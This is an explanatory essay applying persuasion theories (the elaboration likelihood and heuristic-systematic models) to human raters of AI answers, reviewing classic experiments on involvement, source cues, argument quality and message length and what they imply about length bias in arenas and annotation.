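# Surface cues and argument quality when raters have little time, motivation or knowledge

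## How persuasion theories separate careful from cursory judgment

Persuasion research, a branch of social psychology, studies how messages change people's attitudes, meaning their general evaluations of people, objects and issues. Two theories from around 1980 organise much of it: Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (ELM) and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model (HSM). Both theories start from the observation that people sometimes weigh the content of a message and sometimes go by something easier to notice, such as the speaker's credentials, the length of the text or the applause of an audience. In both, which of these a person does depends on whether they want to get the judgment right and whether they are able to.

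Researchers developed the theories to explain how people respond to speeches, advertisements and policy proposals. They bear on artificial intelligence because developers and researchers now ask large numbers of people to compare answers from AI models, and use the verdicts to train and rank the models. Some of these people are paid annotators. Others are volunteers who vote in arenas, public websites that show two answers from unnamed models. If raters work in haste, or on subjects they know little about, both theories imply that length and formatting will sway them more than they would sway a careful expert, and that accuracy will sway them less. Finding out whether raters do work that way requires evidence and a precise account of what the theories predict.

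### Elaboration and its two conditions

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced conflicting results. An expert source made a message more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others, and backfired in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, argued that researchers could make sense of these results by considering how much the audience was thinking. They defined elaboration as "the extent to which a person carefully thinks about issue-relevant information". It ranges from no thought about the arguments to thinking through every one completely. For example, if the Secretary of the Treasury proposed a tax plan, one citizen might go to the library, consult tax attorneys and recalculate a year's taxes under the new rules. Another might support the plan because the Secretary seems credible.

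Motivation and ability determine the likelihood of elaboration. Motivation depends on things like personal stakes and how much someone enjoys thinking. Ability depends on knowledge of the topic, the clarity of the message and freedom from distraction. Careful judgment needs both, so a person who badly wants to evaluate a message but lacks the knowledge may have to rely on the credibility of its source.

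The model has seven postulates. People want to hold correct attitudes, but how much they are willing or able to elaborate varies with the person and the situation. Any variable can affect persuasion by serving as an argument, by serving as a peripheral cue, or by changing the amount or direction of elaboration. Some variables raise or lower scrutiny fairly even-handedly, so that the merits of good arguments and the flaws of bad ones both become more visible, or both less. Others bias elaboration towards favourable or unfavourable thoughts. The sixth postulate, which matters most for people who rate AI answers, is that peripheral cues "become relatively more important determinants of persuasion" as motivation or ability falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny rises. The seventh is that attitudes based on elaboration last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour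 better than attitudes based on cues.

In a 1976 experiment, Petty, Wells and Brock distracted people who were receiving a message. Distraction reduced scrutiny of both strong and weak arguments, making the strong ones less persuasive and the weak ones more persuasive. Petty and Briñol (2008) explain in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that it interrupted favourable thoughts about the strong arguments and objections to the weak ones. A researcher who had used only weak arguments would have concluded that distraction helps persuasion.

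Elaboration differs from effort, although the two usually go together. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students sitting a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and relates each option to what he remembers of the subject. The other does not care or does not know the material, and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that he has marked "c" twice already and should try "b". The second student may think hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. So the time a rater spends on an answer is weak evidence of careful judgment. Elaboration also does not guarantee a correct verdict, since a diligent student can still reason badly.

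### One feature in several roles

A peripheral cue is a feature that can sway judgment without any weighing of the content. Under the ELM, no fixed list can separate cues, such as prestige and length, from evidence, because Petty and Cacioppo count as an argument any information that helps a person evaluate something on the dimensions central to that person, and people differ in what they find central.

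Their illustration is an imaginary cigarette advertisement. A couple ride horses through mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For smokers over fifty who worry about their health, the twenty statements may be arguments, provided they contain good information about tar. For teenagers who do not smoke, the same list may work as a cue: there seem to be many reasons, so the brand must be good. The scenery changes places too. It is decoration to an older non-smoker, but to a teenage smoker who cares about image it is relevant information about the product. (Some critics go further and deny that cues and arguments differ in kind at all.)

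Experiments on the number of arguments in a message support part of this. Adding weak reasons makes a message more persuasive to people with little motivation or ability to think, because they in effect count the reasons. Petty and Briñol report that adding the same reasons makes the message less persuasive when people think hard.

The length of an AI answer can play all the roles that the ELM allows. It is a cue when a rater infers from the amount of text alone that the answer must be thorough. It is an argument when the rater prefers the long answer because the extra text contains something the question called for, such as a drug interaction that a shorter answer left out. It can also be an obstacle to scrutiny, when there is so much text that the rater gives up checking it. In that case, length need not favour the long answer. It makes a sound long answer harder to tell from an unsound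 one, so the rater may rely on some other cue, such as a confident tone.

In principle, an experimenter can distinguish the roles length plays in ratings by padding answers with weak material. If ratings rise, raters are using length as a cue. If ratings fall, they are reading the padding and judging it. If the gap between ratings of good and bad answers shrinks, the padding is interfering with scrutiny. Ratings of real answers are harder to interpret because longer answers are often more complete.

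### Heuristics, confidence and the decision to stop thinking

Chaiken's model, the HSM, covers much of the same ground but explains more explicitly how a shortcut works and when people stop using it. Heuristics are simple rules that people learn from experience and store in memory like other knowledge. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood give examples such as "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength". A noticeable cue triggers the rule, and people can use it to reach a judgment without intention or awareness. Systematic processing is the effortful alternative, in which people try to understand all the available information.

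Two principles govern the choice between them. The least-effort principle is that people prefer the method that takes less effort, other things being equal. The sufficiency principle is that they keep going until they are as confident as they want to be. Chaiken and Ledgerwood call this desired level of confidence the sufficiency threshold, and in their account the gap between actual and desired confidence determines how much a person thinks. Suppose a glance at two answers leaves a rater 70 per cent sure which is better. A rater who is content with 60 per cent will stop there, while one who wants 90 per cent will read on if time and knowledge allow.

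It follows that people think harder when they want more confidence in a judgment or have less of it. Higher stakes raise the confidence they want, and an unwelcome cue can lower the confidence they have. In a 1997 study, Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken showed students an opinion poll of their peers on a campus issue. A poll that went against the students' own interests seemed to undermine their confidence and led them to think more about the arguments. A congenial poll appeared to give them as much confidence as they wanted, and they sided with their interests.

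Heuristic and systematic processing can also run at the same time. When a cue and the content point the same way, their effects can add up, so a credible source still helps a message whose arguments people have examined and found good. When the content contradicts the cue, close reading tends to cancel the cue's influence. When the evidence is thin or ambiguous, the cue can bias how people interpret it. In a 1998 experiment described in Chaiken and Ledgerwood's review, Darke, Chaiken and colleagues told some students that 80 per cent of their fellow students supported a plan for comprehensive exams, and told others that 80 per cent opposed it. They gave no arguments either way. Students whom the plan would not affect simply moved towards the majority. Students whom it would affect came up with their own thoughts, which leaned towards the majority and then shaped their attitudes. Careful people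 may also keep using a cue but use it with more discrimination. The affected students gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 people than to a poll of ten, while the unaffected students ignored the difference.

The ELM seems closer to the HSM than Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest. They say that the ELM treats its two routes to persuasion, the central route through arguments and the peripheral route through cues, as mutually exclusive. But Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum on which cues become only "relatively" less important with more scrutiny, and their fifth postulate already allows for biased elaboration. O'Keefe's outside summary, *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, treats the routes as idealised extremes, with a mixture expected in between. On this reading, the remaining difference is that in the ELM cues have less influence as scrutiny increases, whereas in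 the HSM a cue may keep its influence or work through the scrutiny.

The HSM also has a fuller account of motives. Besides wanting to be accurate, people may want to defend a position they already hold or make a good impression on someone. In an experiment by Chen, Shechter and Chaiken (1996), participants expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose view they knew. Those primed to get along with others listed as many thoughts about the issue as those primed to be accurate, but their thoughts leaned towards the partner's view. Similarly, an annotator who wonders what the client wants to hear could think hard without trying to work out which answer is better.

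### The pattern that identifies a cursory judge

People rarely know which features swayed them, so researchers infer this from how judgments shift. They vary argument quality and a cue independently, usually after pretesting which arguments draw favourable thoughts, and they also vary people's motivation or ability. They then look for an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. As motivation or ability rises, argument quality should affect judgments more and the cue should affect them less.

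Chaiken's first test of the HSM, in 1980, produced almost exactly this pattern. Students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for a policy such as moving from semesters to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same issue in a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. The first group was persuaded more by six arguments than by two, regardless of the administrator's likeability, and also recalled more of the arguments, as Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount. Likeability swayed the second group, but the number of arguments did not. Chaiken used the number of arguments to vary content, although ELM research often treats it as a cue. If the second group had been following the rule that length equals strength, six arguments should have persuaded them more than two as well.

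A cue effect does not by itself show that people are judging carelessly, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Each row gives the points that stronger arguments, or greater length, add to a rating out of 100.

| Imaginary raters | Time per answer | Added by stronger arguments | Added by greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 minutes | 4 | 12 |
| Group A | 30 minutes | 24 | 3 |
| Group B | 2 minutes | 20 | 12 |
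| Group B | 30 minutes | 20 | 12 |

A study that gave everyone two minutes and measured only the effect of length would find a 12-point effect in both groups and could not distinguish them. Group A behaves exactly as the theories predict. Group B recognizes good arguments as well in two minutes as in thirty and favors long answers in both cases, perhaps because its members value completeness.

Measuring both effects in the two-minute condition alone would be of limited help, because the size of each effect depends on how far apart the experimenter set the strong and weak arguments, or the long and short answers. If the weak arguments had been much worse, Group A's argument effect might have been 10 points instead of 4. Comparing conditions avoids most of this difficulty, because the materials stay the same and only the time changes. With more time, the effect of arguments in Group A rises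 by 20 points and the effect of length falls by 9, while neither effect changes in Group B.

In the HSM, cues can add to careful reading or bias it, so a cue effect that survives in the thirty-minute condition would not prove that people were still skimming. The growing effect of argument quality is the safer sign of careful reading, since both theories predict it. O'Keefe notes that in dual-process models, the level of elaboration changes the relative weight of argument quality and credibility, but argument quality can still matter when elaboration is low, and credibility when it is high.

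*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with what they reward. In its data on real AI answers, length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature. With the prompt and model held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, against 1.93 for lists and headings. These figures leave little doubt that raters gave longer answers higher marks, but they don't show whether raters used length as a shortcut for judging quality or found more of what they wanted in the longer answers.

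Some of the study's other results look closer to the interaction. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher and the weight on relevance to the prompt was 1.43 points lower, as one would expect if people were scrutinising less. But controversy doesn't measure motivation or ability. People may care more about controversial topics, and may also think that a fair answer to a disputed question has to be longer. The weight on length also rose with the length of the prompt, which could mean that answers to complicated questions are hard to check, or just that they need to be longer.

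### How people compare AI answers

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, reproduces a simple task in which the annotator decides which of two responses to a question about flavourings for beef patties is more helpful. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other, which is marked as chosen, mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then says that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. Estimates of where the reader looked show that attention concentrated on that odd phrase. Some projects also ask annotators to explain their choice or score each response.

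In an arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two models whose names are hidden, and then votes. On compar:IA, the French government's arena, the two answers appear together once both are ready. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the site and its data, says that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. It adds that a quick response may seem more reliable than a slow one. Speeches and advertisements do not have this cue.

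The theories' terms apply fairly well to rating model answers. The answer is the message and the rater is its audience. Accuracy, relevance and sound reasoning correspond to argument quality, and length, headings and tone are the obvious candidates for cues. Source prestige, the classic cue in laboratory studies, is mostly absent when the models are anonymous. Ability is the rater's knowledge of the subject and the time available. Motivation is harder to map. An arena user has asked a question and may want the answer, but the vote has little consequence for them. An annotator may have no interest in the topic but wants to be paid.

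Instructions to annotators can encourage both careful and cursory judgment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference judgments, recruited people through the paid-research site Prolific and told them that the task should take about three to four minutes. It also required a detailed justification and warned that careless submissions could not be accepted. Negotiation experiments that Chaiken and Ledgerwood review suggest that time pressure and accountability have opposite effects. Business students bargaining over a car often assumed, mistakenly, that one side's gain must be the other's loss. They were less likely to revise this assumption when they were short of time, and more likely to when they expected experts to review their decisions. The time needed also depends on the task, since a few minutes might be enough for a recipe but far too little for a legal question.

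Annotators' written justifications may not show everything that influenced them, because on the HSM's account people can apply heuristics without noticing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which presents a dataset of preferences between AI answers, told annotators to focus on substance, then used a language model to classify the reasons they gave. Factors close to the dataset's own quality criteria, such as correctness and clarity, appeared in 90.1 per cent of the justifications, and stylistic factors in only 5.9 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that its guidance worked. That may be right, but style could also have influenced annotators without their noticing. In an experiment by Cohen (2003), liberal students turned against a generous job-training programme when they heard that Democrats opposed it, yet they thought that this information would influence other people and that they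 themselves were relatively unaffected.

These theories fit raters imperfectly, because raters choose between two answers, whereas participants in the classic experiments usually read one message and marked a scale. The theories can still apply to choices. Petty and Cacioppo's unprepared exam-taker is choosing among options, and researchers have applied the HSM to voters choosing among candidates. But having to choose can change how people read. If two answers contradict each other, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, which might prompt some checking. A difference in length is also hard to miss when both answers are on one screen. And a vote counts even a slight preference as a win, so when two answers are equally accurate, a careful rater may still give one the win because of its layout.

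Rating an answer also differs from being the target of persuasion. The students in Chaiken's experiment judged a policy, and the administrator's manner had no bearing on whether trimesters were a good idea. An annotator judges the answer, and how it is written is part of what makes it helpful. The Prolific raters had instructions to consider both content and formatting. Under the ELM's definition, formatting then counts as an argument for any rater who considers it central to a good answer, so a preference for headings is not evidence of skimming. A fair test needs a measure of quality that raters would not dispute as a matter of taste, such as whether they catch a factual error planted in one of the answers.

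## Personal stakes: the 1981 experiment on university examinations

The involved students in Chaiken's 1980 experiment may have preferred six arguments to two simply because they counted them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman ruled this out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981) by giving every listener eight arguments and varying their quality. They also varied the arguments' supposed source and whether the proposal would affect the listener.

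The participants were 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who earned course credit. Each sat in a cubicle and listened over headphones to recorded arguments for a new rule requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject before they could graduate. As a cover story, the researchers told the students that the university's new chancellor was collecting policy proposals, that a campus radio station might broadcast them, and that the psychology department was helping by having the tapes rated for broadcast quality. The researchers asked for each student's own opinion of the examination on the pretext that it might colour those ratings. Nobody had told the students to assess the arguments before the tape played, so any who did so were acting on their own initiative.

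Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, and the other half read that it would be ten years, long after the students had left. Half were told that the tape was based on a report by a class at a local high school, and the rest that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. The same man read every version aloud.

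The strong arguments relied on statistics and other data, such as figures showing that falling test scores had recovered at universities that brought in the examination. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an examination and now held a prestigious academic post. In a pretest, the strong arguments had drawn mainly favourable thoughts and the weak ones mainly objections. The two versions were equally long, and pretest readers found them equally easy to follow.

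### What moved the students' opinions

Crossing the three factors gave eight groups of about 18 students. The researchers combined two measures of opinion into one standardised score. Zero is roughly the average student's score, and one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Higher scores mean a more favourable opinion of the examination.

| Arguments | Next year, Carnegie Commission | Next year, high school class | In ten years, Carnegie Commission | In ten years, high school class |
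|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the examination, strong arguments produced scores about 1.1 higher than weak ones, averaged over the two sources. Naming the Carnegie Commission as the source raised scores by only 0.1. Among students the change would not affect, the effect of the arguments fell to 0.3 and the effect of the source rose to 0.7.

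Students with nothing at stake were slightly more favourable after hearing weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission (0.25) than after hearing strong ones from a high school class (−0.12), but this difference is too small to be sure of in groups of this size. Students with something at stake were much more favourable after hearing the strong arguments from the high school class (0.61) than after hearing the weak ones from the Commission (−0.38).

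The ELM predicts both changes, and Petty and colleagues tested each as an interaction. The test statistic, F, compares the size of a pattern with the amount of variation among people in the same group. With this many students, F must exceed about 3.91 to be significant at the conventional 5 per cent level. It was 6.05 for the arguments and 3.92 for the source.

The second result, that the source had more effect under low stakes, only just reached statistical significance. If one student in the low-stakes Carnegie groups had given an opinion a standard deviation less favourable, the result would probably not have been significant. The source's effect was about 0.6 larger under low stakes than under high, and the 95 per cent confidence interval implied by the test runs from almost exactly zero to about 1.2. The published means suggest an F slightly lower than the one reported, nearer 3.5, if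 the groups were equal in size and the tests on the arguments are a fair guide to how much students within a group varied. Rounding and unequal groups could explain the discrepancy.

So the evidence about cues was weaker than the evidence about arguments, where the interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.4. This matters for AI ratings because people who suspect that inattentive raters judge by length are relying on the evidence about cues.

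The source label was also a fairly weak cue. When students later rated the author's qualifications on an 11-point scale, the Carnegie Commission scored 6.8 and the high school class 5.7. Argument quality affected this rating more. Students who had heard strong arguments gave the author 7.6, and those who had heard weak ones gave 4.9. They seem to have inferred the author's competence more from the arguments than from the label. A more impressive or more absurd source might have had a larger effect at either level of involvement.

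About two years later, the researchers surveyed 18 students who had heard no message, and their opinion of the proposal averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight groups were significantly more favourable than this, and both had heard strong arguments about an examination planned for the following year. In the low-stakes groups, the expert source never raised opinion significantly above the baseline, and part of its advantage may have come from students marking the proposal down when a high school class had written it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a source can make one message do better than another more strongly than the claim that a prestigious name persuades people by itself. The first claim is the relevant one for pairwise votes on AI answers, because raters compare two answers.

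Petty and colleagues suggest that personal stakes make people more sensitive to arguments by giving them more motivation to check the reasons. A mistaken opinion has worse consequences when the issue affects one's own life. They add that people may also find it easier to think about matters that concern them, in which case involvement would affect ability as well as motivation. In this experiment both groups started with the same knowledge of the issue, so motivation is the more likely explanation.

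Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman also noted that persuasion researchers had traditionally used messages that mattered little to their participants. This might explain why so many had found large effects of the source and paid so little attention to content. A researcher who studied only people rating AI answers they had no stake in could similarly overestimate how much length or formatting sways people who need the answers.

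### Remembering an argument and weighing it

After giving their opinions, the students had four minutes to write down as many of the eight arguments as they could. Students given the strong arguments remembered 4.2 on average, and those given the weak ones remembered 3.2. Students who might have to take the examination did not remember significantly more than those who would not. The number of arguments students remembered had almost no correlation with how much they agreed with the proposal (0.05 for the strong version and −0.09 for the weak one).

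For anyone who wants to know whether raters are paying attention, the most useful result in the experiment is that the low-stakes students took in the message about as well as the others. They could report that the author's friend had a prestigious job, but weak reasons like this did much less to turn them against the examination. People can recall an argument without evaluating whether it supports the conclusion, and the students seem to have differed in how often they evaluated it.

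The inference is indirect, because the researchers measured opinions and memory but did not record what students thought as they listened. They reasoned that an argument's quality can affect someone's opinion only if that person has considered its merits. They could also have missed a small difference in memory, and in Chaiken's experiment the involved students did recall more. Careful judgment may often improve memory, but remembering an argument well is poor evidence of having judged it carefully.

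Quizzing annotators on what an answer said will catch those who have not read it, but will miss those who can repeat a false claim accurately and never wondered whether it was true. A company might catch the second group by planting an error in the answer.

### The same test with a razor advertisement

In 1983, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann applied the design to a consumer product in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Petty and Cacioppo had tried this earlier with a shampoo advertisement. As predicted, the quality of the arguments mattered more to students who expected to be able to buy the shampoo. Contrary to prediction, the endorsers' good looks mattered equally to all the students. The researchers decided afterwards that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence that the shampoo worked.

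That explanation is sensible and fits the ELM's claim that one feature can play several roles, but it came after the result. If researchers can reclassify a cue as an argument whenever it still persuades people under scrutiny, the prediction about cues becomes very hard to refute. For the new experiment, the researchers chose a razor after first establishing that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to how good a razor is.

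The participants were 160 undergraduates, 20 in each of eight groups, who read a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements at their own pace. The sixth advertisement was for Edge, a disposable razor that the researchers had made up. Students in the high-involvement groups read that they could choose a brand of razor as a gift, and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The other students expected to choose a toothpaste, and read that the makers were testing Edge only on the East Coast.

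In the strong version, Edge had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor and had a ribbed handle that would not slip. In the weak version, it floated in water "with a minimum of rust" and caused no more nicks than other razors. The endorsers were either two popular sports stars (a golfer and a tennis player) or two unknown middle-aged residents of Bakersfield, California. Students then rated the razor from −4 to +4.

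| Arguments | Choosing a razor, celebrities | Choosing a razor, ordinary people | Choosing toothpaste, celebrities | Choosing toothpaste, ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.85 | 0.96 |
| Weak | −1.36 | −1.10 | 1.21 | −0.12 |

Among students about to choose a razor, strong arguments added 3.1 points, while celebrities subtracted 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among students about to choose toothpaste, strong arguments added 0.9 points and celebrities 1.1. Both interactions were clearer than in the examination experiment, with F values of 18.47 for the arguments and 5.94 for the endorsers against a threshold of about 3.9. The new study therefore strengthened the evidence about cues considerably, but it came from the same researchers at the same university, so independent replications would have to show how general the pattern is.

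The toothpaste group still liked the razor significantly better when the arguments for it were good. The examination experiment had left open whether people with little at stake respond to argument quality, because the corresponding difference there was small and not significant. Since even people with little reason to care about a product notice some of the difference in quality, hurried or bored AI raters may pick the more accurate answer more often than chance without judging carefully.

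Celebrities also had less influence on what students said they would do than on what they said they liked. Students rated how likely they were to buy Edge on a four-point scale, averaging 2.23 after strong arguments and 1.68 after weak ones, while the endorsers made no significant difference. People may discount a cue once they imagine spending money. Voting for an AI answer involves no spending, so it is more like saying that one likes a razor than like buying one.

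The results for memory were close to those of 1981. Students recalled an average of 1.75 of the five claims about the razor, and no factor in the design, including involvement, changed that number. More involved students were more likely to remember seeing a razor advertisement (81 per cent against 64) and to name the brand (60 per cent against 42). Having a razor to choose apparently made students notice what the advertisement was for but did not help them remember its claims.

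Petty and colleagues also tried to measure thinking directly by asking students to write down what they had thought while looking at the advertisement. Students listed little more than one thought each about the product, and involvement did not affect the number. The researchers attributed this to the delay, since students made their lists only after finishing the whole booklet. They may well be right, but the evidence for deeper thinking in both experiments still comes from the pattern of opinions.

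### Sharing the job of judging

People may also think harder when they alone are responsible for a judgment. The examination arguments came from *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, a 1980 paper by Petty, Harkins and Williams. In their experiment, people who shared responsibility for an evaluation put less thought into it than people who were solely responsible. Social loafing is psychologists' term for the general tendency to work less hard in a group.

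*Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985) reports two small experiments, with 23 and 41 participants, on a task closer to rating AI answers, in which people judged options by weighing several features of each. Those who shared responsibility used less of the available information and simpler strategies than those who judged alone. In the second experiment, a formula that gave each piece of information a fixed weight also predicted judgments better for people who judged alone, which suggests that they applied their standards more consistently.

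People in groups work hard rather than loaf when they believe that their own effort affects the group's performance and that the performance has consequences. An arena voter has little reason to believe either. One vote among many thousands barely moves a ranking, and the voter gains nothing if the ranking is accurate. The ELM therefore predicts that the quality of the answers will affect the vote less, and their length and layout will affect it more, than if that one vote decided the ranking.

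The examination experiment gives reason to expect some exceptions. A person who asks an arena whether a tax deduction applies to them may read both answers closely because the answer affects them, while someone who types in a riddle to test the models has no such reason. An arena also differs from a shared evaluation because the user who asked the question is often the only person who will ever judge that pair of answers. Voters who know this may feel more responsible than the size of the crowd would suggest.

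If several paid annotators score the same pair and a developer averages the results, each can leave the hard checking to the others, unless someone reviews their individual work. Pay also adds a different kind of motivation. In the razor study, Petty and colleagues distinguish a stake in the issue or product from a stake in the response, where people care mainly about the reward or approval their answer will bring. Both of their experiments raised the stake in the issue or product, whereas an annotator who wants to keep a job has a stake in the response.

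More votes make up for low effort only when careless voters err in different directions. If 10,000 people glance at two answers and choose more or less at random, their errors largely cancel, and the minority who checked can still decide the result. But if most of them lean towards the longer answer after a glance, adding voters only gives a more precise estimate of that bias.

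## Knowledge and message length: the 1985 experiment on environmental policy

The examination and razor experiments varied how much students cared, and used a prestigious source and a famous endorser as cues. Anonymous AI answers have neither, but raters constantly see differences in their length and may have to judge answers on subjects they know little about. Psychologists studied both length and knowledge in the 1980s, starting with the number of arguments in a message.

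### Counting arguments

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports the experiment with two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable administrator. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments moved opinions 1.7 points further than two did on a 15-point scale. Among the other students, the difference was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The likeable administrator moved opinions further than the unlikeable one by 1.4 points among students who expected no discussion and by 0.6 points among those who did.

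Each group behaved as the HSM predicts, but the evidence that the groups differed is weak. Chaiken tested this directly, and neither interaction was close to significant (p = 0.24 for the arguments and 0.25 for likeability). Differences at least this large would appear about one time in four even if involvement had no influence on either effect. A significant effect in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the two effects differ, since they may fall just on either side of the significance threshold.

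Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave a clearer result. Some students read that a switch to trimesters would come in 1981, and others read 1985. Among those given the later date, opinions moved 4.7 points after a single argument from a likeable administrator and only 2.2 after five arguments from an unlikeable one. Among those given the earlier date, they moved 2.8 and 3.7 points respectively. This interaction was significant, but Chaiken had changed the administrator's manner and the number of arguments together, so either could have been responsible.

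Chaiken also telephoned the students from the first experiment about ten days later. Those who expected to discuss a different topic and had read the likeable administrator's interview had lost over a third of their initial change of opinion, while the involved students had kept most of theirs. Arenas record votes immediately, so a preference that would fade within days counts as much as one that would last.

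Chaiken's involved students may still have been counting the arguments without judging their quality. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested this possibility by varying both the number and the quality of the arguments. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes how undergraduates read an editorial that gave three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a campus policy. Among students with little involvement, nine arguments were more persuasive than three regardless of quality. Among highly involved students, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three weak ones. The involved students must have noticed that the weak arguments were bad, because counting alone would have made nine more persuasive than three.

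*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes a later study that did not find this pattern. The researchers again compared three arguments with nine, and raised involvement by letting some students vote on questions for their own final examination. The number of arguments made no significant difference in either group. The result for involved students isn't much of a problem for the theory, because the arguments were of moderate quality and more of them might not sway a careful reader either way. But uninvolved students should have found nine arguments more persuasive. The researchers suggest that mentioning a final examination made everyone more diligent, which is plausible, but the study's check showed that the two groups did differ in involvement.

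In newer experiments, Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala found another reason extra arguments may not help. In one, 369 people saw an Instagram post that gave either three or nine reasons to like a brand of cold-brew coffee. Nine reasons made the author seem more expert but also more biased. Ratings of the coffee rose slightly, while interest in trying it did not change. In another, ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer did no better than one. People can easily imagine that a reviewer has a stake in a restaurant, but they have less reason to suspect an unnamed AI model of a hidden agenda, so suspicion may offset less of the appeal of a long AI answer.

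### The same arguments in twice as many words

Extra arguments give a reader something new to consider, but one AI answer can be longer than another while making the same points. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) came closer to this case in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They wrote a long and a short version of every argument, with essentially the same information in both.

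The participants were 120 psychology students at the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee. In the first session, they had two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and another two to list relevant things they had done. The researchers counted the items, without checking their accuracy, to measure how much each student could bring to mind. Thirty-nine students listed fewer than four items, 41 listed four to six, and 40 listed more than six.

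A week or two later, each student read an interview with a supposed biology graduate student, who said he was "not very strongly in favor of preservation" and gave three reasons. In the strong version, he argued that regulation cost jobs, that the world would need the land to grow food, and that domestic coal and shale oil would reduce dependence on foreign oil. He backed these points with facts from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. In the weak version, he argued that future generations would not be around to enjoy the environment because a nuclear war would have destroyed most life, and that industrialists disliked regulation because it reduced their profits. He relied on authorities such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company.

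Long arguments averaged about 160 words each. Short ones averaged 83 words in the strong version and 71 in the weak. In a pretest, readers rated the long and short versions as similarly strong and similarly easy to follow.

The students then gave their own opinions on a 15-point scale, where a higher number meant less support for preservation and so more agreement with the speaker. Their average starting score was 2.2. The researchers adjusted the final scores for small differences in students' starting scores.

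| Items listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| More than 6 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among the least knowledgeable students, long messages produced scores 1.5 points higher than short ones (F = 6.73; the threshold for significance was about 3.9). In the other two groups, length added 0.2 points or less. Among the most knowledgeable, strong arguments produced scores 1.1 points higher than weak ones, a difference that was barely significant (F = 3.94).

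Weak arguments, if anything, persuaded the least knowledgeable students more than strong ones did, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The long, weak message persuaded them most and the short, strong one least. If people voted on AI answers in the same way, a long, bad answer would beat a short, good one among voters who did not know the subject.

The theory predicts differences between groups, however, and the evidence for those is weaker. The overall interaction between knowledge and argument strength narrowly missed significance (F = 2.78, p < 0.07), and the one between knowledge and length missed by more (F = 1.84, p < 0.17). These tests cover any kind of difference among the three groups. Wood and colleagues also tested specifically for a steady rise or fall from the least to the most knowledgeable group, which suits the prediction better. On that test, the result was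 significant for argument strength (F = 5.63) but not for length (F = 2.85, p < 0.10).

The means and tests imply that the effect of length was about 1.4 points larger for the least knowledgeable students than for the most knowledgeable. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 3.0, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a very large one. As in the 1981 experiment, the evidence that people who can judge carefully rely less on cues is weaker than the evidence that they respond more to arguments. The experiment was also small, with 8 to 14 students in each of its twelve groups.

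The extra words in the long messages added some detail, which a student who knew little about the environment might reasonably have found useful. The pretest makes this less likely to explain the whole effect. So does the fact that, after reading, the least knowledgeable students rated the quality of the long messages only about half a point higher than that of the short ones on a 15-point scale.

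### Whether knowledge made the difference

Wood and colleagues measured students' knowledge rather than assigning it, so the results may be due to something else that knowledgeable students had in common, most obviously an interest in the environment. In a pretest, people who listed more items also felt more involved in the issue, with a correlation of 0.51. The number of relevant things students had done also predicted their change of opinion better than the number of facts they listed. A student who has cleared litter from a river probably knows more about pollution than most students, but probably also cares more about it.

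Wood and colleagues checked whether a general trait, such as being quick to fill in lists, could explain the results. How much students could list about a different topic, psychological research, did not predict how far their opinions on the environment moved. This makes a general trait unlikely, but interest in the environment could still explain the results, since someone can care about the environment without caring about psychological research. The researchers argue that interest probably works by bringing more knowledge to mind. They may be right, but an experiment that raised one without the other would test this better.

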